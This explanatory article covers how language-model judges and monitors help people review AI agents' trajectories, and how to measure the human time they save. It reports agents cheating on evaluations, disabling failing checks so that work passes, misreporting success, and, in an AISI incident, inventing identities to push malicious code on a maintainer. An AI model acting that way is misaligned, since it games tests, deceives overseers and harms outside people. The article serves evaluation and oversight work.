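# AI-assisted review of agent trajectories: how far it stretches human evaluation time

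## Agent trajectories, human reviewers and the crossover date

In AI-assisted review of agent trajectories, language models read the records of AI agents' work before people do, so that a few people can evaluate a large amount of it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result, and picks its next action, until it finishes or hits a limit. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers. Laboratories and government institutes also run them on test tasks to find out what they can do and how they behave. In both cases somebody has to decide whether the work was good, and agents now produce far more of it than people have time to read.

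### What a trajectory contains

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run. Many authors call it a transcript or a log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three parts. The first is the inputs, which are the task, the rules, the available tools and any standing instructions. The second is the loop, which contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, including error messages. The third is the final submission and its grade.

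In practice the record can have gaps. The instructions may come from several places (the test's designers, the software around the model, the model's developer), and it can take effort to work out what the agent saw. The agent's written reasoning is also patchy. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules, because the model varies how much it writes from one action to the next.

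Suppose a company's nightly billing program crashes whenever a customer has two addresses, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent spends forty steps reading code and reproducing the crash, then tries two repairs. Each stops the crash but causes a safety check to fail, because the invoices no longer add up to the orders. At step 61, the agent turns the check off. The next eighty steps are harmless. The agent renames a confusing variable, updates the documentation and runs the tests. In its final message, it correctly reports that the crash no longer occurs and that all 212 tests pass, but some customers will now pay twice.

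In a similar real case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that OpenAI's o4-mini, when asked to fix a bug that made a check fail, disabled the check instead, and its solution passed.

An engineer who read the whole billing run would probably notice step 61. But Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for this kind of reading, reports that a single trajectory can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A trajectory of 300,000 tokens is about as long as 225,000 words of English. Reading that once at 240 words a minute would take more than fifteen hours, and the real time would be longer because much of the trajectory is code and machine output, which people read more slowly.

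Some runs are far larger. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 runs on hacking puzzles, each with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) puts some recent evaluations at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Such totals may count the same text many times, since a model takes in its own history again at each step, so the record a person would have to read is probably much shorter. Even modest trajectories add up to a lot of reading, however. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, collected 6,390 of them, many longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all.

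### Why people read more than the result

Most tests of agents report only whether the agent passed or failed, and the billing run would pass. The obvious worry is cheating, which AISI defines as going outside a task's scope or rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. CAISI searched its old test records and found agents that had looked up the answers to hacking puzzles online, and others that had copied a bug's fix from a later version of the same software. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

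Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test for agents. The test's main measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. By subtraction, agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks, which is consistent with those tasks being faulty. However, the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was less likely to find flaws that let agents pass undeservedly. Transluce found that another test was missing some software packages, and adding them raised GPT-4o's score from 68.6% to 78%. Wynne and Ududec found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks and that the scoring had counted these refusals as failures.

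Agents can also take harmful steps, which may not affect the score. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the episode doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Staff discovered the problem through an alert about unusual network traffic. They then had to go back through all the runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, to find out what else had happened.

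Checking the result is sometimes enough. A computer-checked proof, for example, is correct however the agent found it. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests won't always be enough, because a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The second reason seems to me the stronger one for anyone who must set up a review, since the faults that matter most are the ones nobody wrote a test for.

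### Three kinds of assistant

Plain text search replaces some of the reading. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find refusals. They found a few but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Language models handle varied wording better, and evaluators now use them for three tasks.

A judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and gives a verdict or score against a written rubric, which sets out what counts as a fault. "Scanner" and "autograder" are common names for roughly the same thing. The judge that CAISI (2025) built puts the trajectory into a template with background on the task and examples of the behaviour in question, sends the filled template to three models, and combines their scores. A judge gives the first verdict and finds the relevant place in the trajectory, so the human reader does not have to. If its rubric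 covered disabling checks, it could point the engineer in the billing example to step 61. CAISI had its judges return message numbers for this reason.

A summarizer is a language model that shortens a trajectory for a human reader, who still makes the decision. Transluce's tool Docent does this, and also groups similar trajectories, searches them and answers questions about them. Summaries reduce reading time. A summary might shorten the billing run to a page, but the reader's decision would then depend on whether that page included step 61.

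A monitor is a judge that runs over all or most trajectories and flags some for human attention, so that people never open the rest. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. One model searched the run records for signs of cheating, a stronger model weighed the evidence on the flagged runs, and people then checked every run labelled as cheating and a few unflagged runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar process at METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs among roughly a thousand, and several people check each flagged run.

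The AI judge's own reliability also needs checking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. Mohl and colleagues report mixed results. Their judges found real flaws in five widely used tests, including some that people could hardly have found unaided, but missed other flaws, and their performance varied a lot from test to test.

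### The review budget

The review budget is the number of hours of competent human review available in a given period. Five people who can each spare ten hours a week have a weekly budget of fifty hours, enough to read three of the fifteen-hour trajectories above. Competence matters because a reviewer who doesn't know why invoices should add up to orders could read step 61 and see nothing wrong.

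Reading trajectories takes up only part of human evaluation time. People also write rubrics, check flags and argue over hard cases. Mohl and colleagues had their graders settle the ambiguous cases together, which takes several people's time for a single trajectory. METR estimates that its thousand or so runs should take about a day, but that the whole process, with repairs and checking, typically takes at least one to two weeks. AISI says that cheating adds to this work and delays results.

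Reading only a few trajectories saves time, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. For example, it found that o4-mini passed tests without a genuine fix in 5 of 498 tasks. Someone who read 20 of the 498 trajectories at random would have had about an 81% chance of seeing none of those five.

### The time horizon

Estimating how fast the work is outgrowing the budget requires a measure of the work. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to make attempts and averages the times of the successful ones. It has the agent try the same tasks, then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

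METR itself cautions that this is not the length of time an agent can work on its own. It measures the difficulty of a task, with human hours as the unit. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour time horizon doesn't tell a reviewer how long the agent ran or how much text it left behind. Nor do small jobs add up to a big one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. (The reviewer, of course, still has a thousand trajectories.)

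The measure is also rough. One of its main authors, in a note for METR, cites Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The tasks come mostly from software and research. On visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

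The time horizon itself also depends on somebody having reviewed the trajectories. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with enormous uncertainty. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

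### The crossover question

The time horizon is a rough measure, but it has grown exponentially, doubling at a fairly steady pace. The number of runs can also grow quickly, since anyone with the money can start another thousand. Reviewers' hours grow slowly, because an organisation has to hire and train people. At some point, called the crossover date, the human time needed to evaluate agents' work exceeds the review budget. Assistance increases the amount of work that each hour of review covers by a factor called the multiplier. The question is how long this delays the crossover date.

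The crossover date will differ between organisations. One that insists on people reading every trajectory in full may have passed it already, while one whose agents do small, easily checked jobs may be years away. Much depends on how review time grows with task difficulty, which the time horizon doesn't measure. An engineer might check a repair that would have taken ten hours by running it for ten minutes, but a subtle mistake in a piece of research might take longer to find than the research took to do. The METR author's note gives some reason for pessimism, because as agents improve they may need help less often but will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human labour to deal with.

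If the work keeps doubling, a single improvement in assistance, however large, only delays the crossover. To prevent it permanently, the assistance would have to keep improving too. That could happen, because judges are also language models and get better along with the agents. But saving review time helps only if the review still catches the same problems. The engineer in the billing example could cut review time to almost nothing by reading only the final message before approving the change, but could then miss problems that a fuller review would catch.

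## Defining and measuring what assistance saves

Reading only the final message might cut the billing review from two hours to one minute, so hours saved mean little unless we also know what the reviewer missed.

The escape rate is the share of trajectories that pass review with a fault that an independent audit would find. The multiplier is the human time per trajectory without assistance divided by the human time with it, at the same escape rate. If people need 30 minutes per trajectory unaided and 10 minutes with an AI judge's help, and the escape rate is 1% either way, the multiplier is 3.

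In an independent audit, somebody reviews a sample again without knowing the first verdict. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of invented information in agents' industrial work, people annotated 225 trajectories without seeing the AI judge's output, so that it couldn't sway them. At 8 to 12 minutes each, that took 30 to 45 hours, which also count as review time.

### Four jobs of review

People review trajectories for different reasons, and the same assistant can be worth a lot for one job and almost nothing for another.

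Suppose a team wants to find the faulty runs among 1,000. Ten are faulty, and a monitor flags 50 runs that include eight of the ten. People opening runs at random would have to read about 800 to find eight faulty ones, so the monitor gives a multiplier of 16 (800 divided by 50). In general, the multiplier is the monitor's recall divided by the share of runs it flags, assuming that readers recognise a fault when they see it and take equally long over flagged and unflagged runs. The multiplier of 16 applies only if the team can accept missing two faulty runs. To miss only one, people would also have to read about half of the 950 unflagged runs, for a total of about 525. Unaided readers would have to read about 900, so the multiplier falls to 1.7.

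The calculation requires the monitor's recall, which studies of judges don't always measure. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human opinions on AI judges' work, people reviewed only trajectories in which a judge had flagged an error, because reading the others would have taken more effort. Its labels can show how often a flag is right but not how many faulty trajectories went unflagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for mostly measuring whether judges agree with people, without establishing what the judges miss.

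An organisation that publishes a failure rate needs to know how common faults are, but it doesn't need to find each one. An LLM judge can miss individual faults and still help, if people label enough trajectories to correct for its errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the judge this way, to supplement human ratings, although there is a limit to how much labelling it can save.

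The saving can be modest in practice. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges from different companies read 150 runs that automatic scoring had marked as failures. People read the 74 runs on which the judges disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. In the final count, 15.3% of the failure marks were wrong. Reading 104 runs instead of 150 is a multiplier of about 1.4, provided the judges were right about the 46 that no person read. Skipping the 30 would have raised it to about 2, but nobody would have checked whether the judges were wrong when they agreed. The sample contained no runs marked as successes, so the audit couldn't estimate how often automatic scoring marks failed runs as successes.

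Certifying that faults are rare takes more human reading, because people have to audit many runs and find no faults before an organisation lets an agent work unreviewed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, calculates how many. If a share q of runs is faulty, the chance that k audited runs are all clean is (1 − q)^k, which falls below 5% when k reaches about 3/q. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 0.85% of runs are faulty takes 352 clean audits, or about 59 hours at ten minutes each. An AI judge may make each audit quicker, but it can't replace the human auditor, because the audit must also catch faults the judge would miss.

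The engineer with the billing repair has to accept or reject one piece of work. They can't decide from a low average failure rate, and they can't save time by skipping this run. Assistance can only shorten the reading, and they will still have to do some of it.

### Agent-as-a-Judge

Some reported savings are far larger. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three AI systems attempt 55 software tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three human experts spent about 58 hours judging the results separately and another 28.5 hours reaching a consensus. An AI judge that could open the project's files and check each requirement against them took 118 minutes and cost about $31. It agreed with the experts' consensus around 90% of the time, with rates from 84% to 92% depending on the system under review and the records the judge could use.

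That is about 44 times the throughput, but the ratio doesn't show how much more people can review, because it compares human minutes with machine minutes and a review budget contains only human ones. If nobody reads anything, assistance uses none of the budget and the multiplier would be infinite. The human total also includes three people's work and a long debate. One expert working alone would have taken about 19 hours, or ten times as long as the judge.

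Agreement is also a poor guide to escapes. By the experts' count, one of the systems, GPT-Pilot, completed only 1 of the 55 tasks in full, but the judge passed 3. At least two of those passes were therefore wrong, even though the judge agreed with the experts on about 85% of GPT-Pilot's individual requirements. Another system, MetaGPT, met just 22% of its individual requirements, so a judge that failed every requirement without reading anything would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time. Zhuge and colleagues warn about this problem. On single requirements, though, the judge did about as well as an individual expert, since the experts agreed with their consensus only 76% to 93% of the time.

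AI judges have developed considerably since 2024. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes many that run code, query databases or look up facts before they decide. But it finds that these abilities bring uneven gains on standard tests, and it lists cost and reliability among the open problems.

Published savings also depend heavily on what researchers hold constant. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI cut evaluation time by 96%, and a software study in which it could replace 9% to 33% of human labelling without significantly changing how well the labellers agreed. These savings would be multipliers of 25 and 1.1 to 1.5, respectively. Only the software figures come with a check that something, in this case labeller agreement, stayed the same. The two studies covered different tasks, so the gap between their figures doesn't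 measure how much that condition reduces savings.

### The price of an escaped fault

An organisation may reasonably accept a review that is faster and somewhat worse. Lijo's paper offers a way to decide when. It compares two workflows, one with AI and one without, and has an auditor check the finished work from both without knowing which is which. Lijo had in mind people who use AI to produce a piece of work, but the definitions carry over to people who use it to review one. If T is the human time per task and D the share of tasks that end with an undetected defect, then

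time saved = 1 − T(assisted) / T(unaided)

excess escaped defects = D(assisted) − D(unaided)

When assistance lets no extra defects through, the time saved gives the multiplier directly. Saving 40% of the time is a multiplier of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. When assistance saves time but lets more defects through, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the excess defects per task to get the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks breaks even at 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than ten hours to fix. That might be acceptable if the defects are typos in the documentation, but probably not if they charge customers twice.

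Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants, who worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers, so using the model saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to catch and undo.

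The auditor can miss defects too. If the auditor misses the same share in both workflows, the measured difference between the workflows will be smaller than the real one, but these misses can't produce a difference where none exists.

### How long to keep checking

Lijo also models the checking itself, borrowing a formula from wartime research on searching for targets at sea. If a piece of work contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

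1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. After κ minutes the reviewer has a 63% chance of having found it, after twice as long 86%, and after three times as long 95%. Each extra minute is worth less than the one before.

The curve shows why a multiplier must compare reviews at the same escape rate. Suppose one trajectory in ten is faulty and κ is 10 minutes. An unaided reviewer who reads for 30 minutes misses faulty trajectories amounting to 0.5% of all trajectories. With a summary, the review takes 10 minutes and the escape rate is 2.2%. An unaided reviewer would reach that same rate in 15 minutes, so the summary's multiplier is 1.5. Dividing 30 minutes by 10 would give 3, but would ignore the rise in escapes.

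In this model, assistance helps most by lowering κ. If a judge points the engineer to step 61, finding the disabled check takes seconds instead of an hour. Halving κ halves the reading needed for any given escape rate. A judge that points to the wrong places could raise κ, since the reviewer spends time there first.

How long a reviewer should read depends on the stakes. Let c be the loss, in minutes, from a fault that gets through, and R the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. Checking is worth the time only if the share of faulty work is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the threshold is 0.85%. A reviewer who minimises the total of reading time, repair time and losses stops reading when the escape rate has fallen to that threshold. The same 0.85% gets through whether the agent fails 30% of the time or 2%, so a better agent only makes the review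 shorter. A tenfold fall in the failure rate saves the reviewer about 11.5 minutes per task, provided the rate stays above the threshold.

The exact result assumes at most one important fault per piece of work, no false alarms and a reviewer who knows the true failure rate. If the detection curves have a different shape, the escape rate no longer stays constant.

### Over-trust

The same model predicts that reviewers who think an agent is better than it is will check less, so they will finish sooner and let more faults through. Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve, although the difference can be zero in some cases. With the numbers above, a reviewer who believes that the agent fails a tenth as often as it does will save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra faults leave the organisation with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. Too little trust wastes less time, about 7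 minutes for a reviewer who overestimates the failure rate tenfold.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a one-page brief with nine figures from three companies' accounts. It could look up the original accounts one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure it let through as 10 hours. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 12 of the 40 briefs in the main comparison.

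When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 briefs. Wrong figures got through in 9 of the 12 briefs that had one, or 22.5% of all briefs. At the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage. It corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed an error, so every wrong figure that got through was one it had not checked. In further trials, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the error rate as unverified, but wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

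The experiment tested only one model and no people, and the model's instructions spelled out the costs. The results also didn't fit the checking formula very well. The formula predicts a gradual change in checking, but when Lijo varied the stated error rate, nearly every review checked either everything or nothing. How people behave when they read agent trajectories has to be tested separately. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who chains AI reviewers, because a clean verdict from the first judge also implies that faults are unlikely.

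### The ceiling on the multiplier

Even well-calibrated reviewers face a limit, which follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an unaided review takes T minutes, and a share s of that time consists of work that assistance can't shorten. The reviewer may have to understand what the customer wanted, look at the decisive evidence in person and make the decision. If assistance makes the rest of the work k times faster, the review takes sT + (1 − s)T/k minutes. The multiplier is therefore

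1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This never exceeds 1/s, however large k becomes. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computer speed in 1967.

If 6 minutes of a 30-minute review are unavoidable, s is 0.2 and the multiplier can't exceed 5. An assistant that makes the other 24 minutes ten times faster gives a multiplier of 3.6. Making them a hundred times faster raises it only to 4.8. After that, the organisation would gain more from shortening the 6 minutes, for example by asking for work that is easier to check.

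Assistance also creates work. If people spend 20 hours writing and testing a rubric for 1,000 trajectories, that adds 1.2 minutes to each and lowers the ceiling in the example from 5 to 4.2. If they use the rubric on only 100 trajectories, it adds 12 minutes to each and the ceiling falls to 1.7. Time spent reading false alarms also lowers the ceiling.

A monitor can exceed this ceiling because people never open most of the trajectories, so they don't spend even the unavoidable minutes on them. The drawback is that the escape rate then depends on the monitor's recall. The ceiling still applies to work that people must accept one piece at a time.

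Review can also be the unavoidable part of a larger job. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, reports that an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Lijo points out that if experts review everything at that pace, even instant, perfect drafts can't make the whole process more than 3.7 times faster. Making review five times faster would raise that limit to about 18.5. OpenAI announced that models work about 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counted only the model's time.

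### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast cancer screening, researchers have measured both how much review work AI saved and what later happened to the women screened. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or one with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores, and two read the riskiest 7%. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading.

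Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, so each reading covered about 1.8 times as many women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the false-positive rate was almost the same.

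Those figures don't show how many cancers each procedure missed. To find out, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that didn't detect them and the next one. Some of these grow quickly and may not have been visible at the screening, so the count overstates the escape rate, but it should do so about equally in both groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

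The 12% difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they could. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. So at a multiplier of about 1.8, the escape rate was probably no higher than without AI, and at worst modestly higher.

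The multiplier counts readings, though, and the trial didn't report minutes. If radiologists spent longer on each mammogram because of the marks and scores, the saving in hours was smaller. The design also kept at least one human reader for nearly every mammogram, so the multiplier could hardly have exceeded 2, however good the software was.

Other trials suggest that the gain in quality depends on the set-up. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a Korean study, single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support.

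Almost five years passed between the first woman's screening and the publication of the interval-cancer results, and the researchers used one version of the software throughout. Agents and judges change every few months, so a follow-up of that length would describe tools few people still used. Blind audits of finished reviews are quicker, but they find only the faults a second reader can see.

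## Building a judge and checking it against human labels

A monitor that catches eight of every ten faulty runs can save a lot of reading. But a team can find out how many it catches only by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are the verdicts of people who have read the same trajectories.

Dubois and colleagues, from AISI, CAISI, METR and several universities and research groups, describe a seven-step procedure for building and checking a judge. A team defines its purpose, organises its trajectories, reads some of them, narrows its question, designs the judge, validates it and uses the results. They acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about this comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, so their advice is closer to a record of experienced people's practice than to a set of tested rules.

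### From a low score to a precise question

The worked example is a judge that detects refusals. Dubois and colleagues had tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They reviewed the runs to find out whether they could trust those scores. First they needed to know how the test awards a pass and what tools, token limit and instructions the agents had.

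Next they assembled a database of 1,247 trajectories from four models. They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of runs on each test. Otherwise, a difference in refusals between two models might only reflect which runs had crashed. At this stage a team can also add information the judge will need, such as the intended solution, without which it is hard to tell a shortcut from a clever answer.

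The third step is to read trajectories by hand, which Dubois and colleagues say people are often tempted to skip. They suggest reading some at random and others that look odd, such as a run that hit its token limit, a success after very few steps, or an agent that solved the hard tasks and failed the easy ones. Some runs deserve a full reading, but for others it may be enough to read the start and end, or the five turns on either side of an interesting moment. Reading the Cybench runs showed that some agents had called a step "too dangerous" and others had stopped halfway.

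The team could then replace "Can we trust the score?" with "Did the agent fail because it refused?", which a judge can answer from the record. They listed what would count as a sign of refusal, from explicit phrases such as "I'm not able to" to less obvious behaviour such as drifting into unrelated activity. For the billing repair, asking "Did the agent disable, delete or weaken a check that had failed?" would lead a judge to step 61, while "Was this good work?" is too vague.

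### Designing the judge

The judge can read the whole trajectory or one piece at a time. Reading pieces takes less compute and makes the judge less likely to overlook something in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues decided against stopping at the first refusal because models sometimes refuse at first and then do the task. Similarly, in the billing run, a judge that saw only steps 55 to 65 would find the disabled check but couldn't tell whether the agent turned it back on at step 90.

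The simplest verdict is a yes or no, and there is some anecdotal evidence that models are more reliable at giving one than at counting. Dubois and colleagues wanted more detail, so they used four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with meaningful progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal without any attempt. Each grade on such a scale needs its own definition, and even then people and judges may draw the lines differently. Mohl and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant ambiguous evidence and 2 a clear violation, and counted scores of 2 or more as flags. Their human graders usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, while the judges often scored them higher, so many disagreements fell at the threshold.

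An "other" category, with a required explanation, lets the judge record faults that nobody foresaw. The judge should also cite the messages that support its verdict, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the trajectory. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation before the verdict and clearly marking where the trajectory begins and ends. When they tried their own judge on a few trajectories, it sometimes continued solving the hacking puzzle instead of grading the attempt.

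They also advise using the most capable recent model and revalidating the set-up whenever the model changes. In tests by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases in which an agent could pass by guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same instructions, caught 44%. For tests with broken tools, the figures were 74% and 17%, though these are based on few cases. A team that switched from the first model to the second without revalidating could lose more than half its recall and not notice.

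### Inspect Scout and Docent

Teams can run a judge with existing software. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, a free, open-source tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. It can analyse thousands of trajectories in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It includes ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable commands and signs that a model suspects it is being tested. For a new question, the user supplies the rubric and the answer format. The tool prompts the model for an explanation that cites message numbers, retries if the answer has the wrong format, and compares the verdicts with human labels.

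Transluce's Docent suits the earlier stage, when a team doesn't yet know what it is looking for. An early success was finding that the InterCode hacking test was missing software packages, a fault that a table of scores would not have revealed.

Later projects were much larger. According to Mohl and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests, and its team used Docent to check runs for six kinds of problem. They discovered a bug that leaked data to one of the agents, and found that in many failed runs the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 2026 another group audited 168 tests with an AI agent. For some tests the audit also covered trajectories, which exposed major problems that examining the tests alone had missed.

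### Recall, precision and false-alarm rate

Validation means comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trajectories are faulty and a judge flags 100.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty trajectories that the judge flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. It wrongly passes the other 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound trajectories that it flags, here 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.53.

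Precision depends on how common faults are, so it doesn't carry over from one set of trajectories to another. If only 5 of the 1,000 trajectories were faulty and the judge had the same error rates, it would flag 4 of them along with about 63 sound ones, and precision would fall to 6%. Accuracy is even less informative. On the original set, this judge classifies 93% of the trajectories correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

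### Finding the faults that the judge missed

A real team can fill in the "not flagged" row only after people read some unflagged trajectories. A random sample would contain few faults, so Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample, in which people read a set number of trajectories from each group: flagged and unflagged, passed and failed, and those with confident and doubtful verdicts.

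The team then has to correct for having read a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose people read 50 of the 100 flagged runs and find 20 faulty, then read 90 of the 900 unflagged runs and find one faulty. Each flagged run in the sample represents two, and each unflagged run represents ten, so the team should estimate that the judge caught 40 faulty runs and missed 10, a recall of 80%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 20 of 21, or 95%.

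In the work of Mohl and colleagues, this correction lowered one judge's estimated recall from 70% to 25%. The judge looked for tests that didn't make clear what form an answer should take. It had flagged 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, which gave the 70% figure before weighting.

Such estimates can also depend heavily on a few runs. In the example above, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 90 unflagged runs is faulty, in which case the team would estimate recall at 100%. If two were faulty, the estimate would be 67%. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading around 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories if one in ten is faulty. They confirmed fewer than 100 for every kind of flaw they studied, even though they read extra flagged runs. Dubois and colleagues labelled about a quarter of their data for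 the refusal judge, and they list the right sample size as an open question.

When real faults are scarce, a team can plant some. While developing their judges, Mohl and colleagues altered tasks so that the tools failed or the answer leaked. They left the planted cases out of the final measurement, which seems right to me, since a deliberate fault may be easier to spot than an accidental one.

One careful person can label something objective, such as whether a command failed, but labelling quality or harm takes several people and a way to settle disagreements. Labellers should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Mohl and colleagues hid the judges' output from the people who labelled their development data, but the graders of the final test could see it, so the reported agreement between judges and humans may be too high.

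Another language model is a poor substitute for human labels, partly because it may share the judge's errors. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had two frontier models check a new test for monitors, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple count then showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that allowed a comparison, so a monitor could have scored well just by picking up that pattern. Repairing the test overturned three of the paper's findings.

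On 400 validation trajectories, the refusal judge had an F1 of 0.998 for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals, and it chose the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these scores.) However, refusals are fairly easy to identify, and a single researcher wrote the labels. Reviewing the results also showed that the rubric did not cover agents that gave up and blamed an unsolvable puzzle or a broken environment. Dubois and colleagues added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same validation set. A new set would have been a better test, because they had just used the old one to improve the rubric.

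The team uses the results only after these steps. It acts on some immediately, such as by rerunning tasks that an agent refused, and uses others as data, for example to compare how often different models refuse. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a judge's findings against other evidence. If the judge labels an agent as struggling, that run should probably also contain more errors or take longer than usual.

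### Wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs

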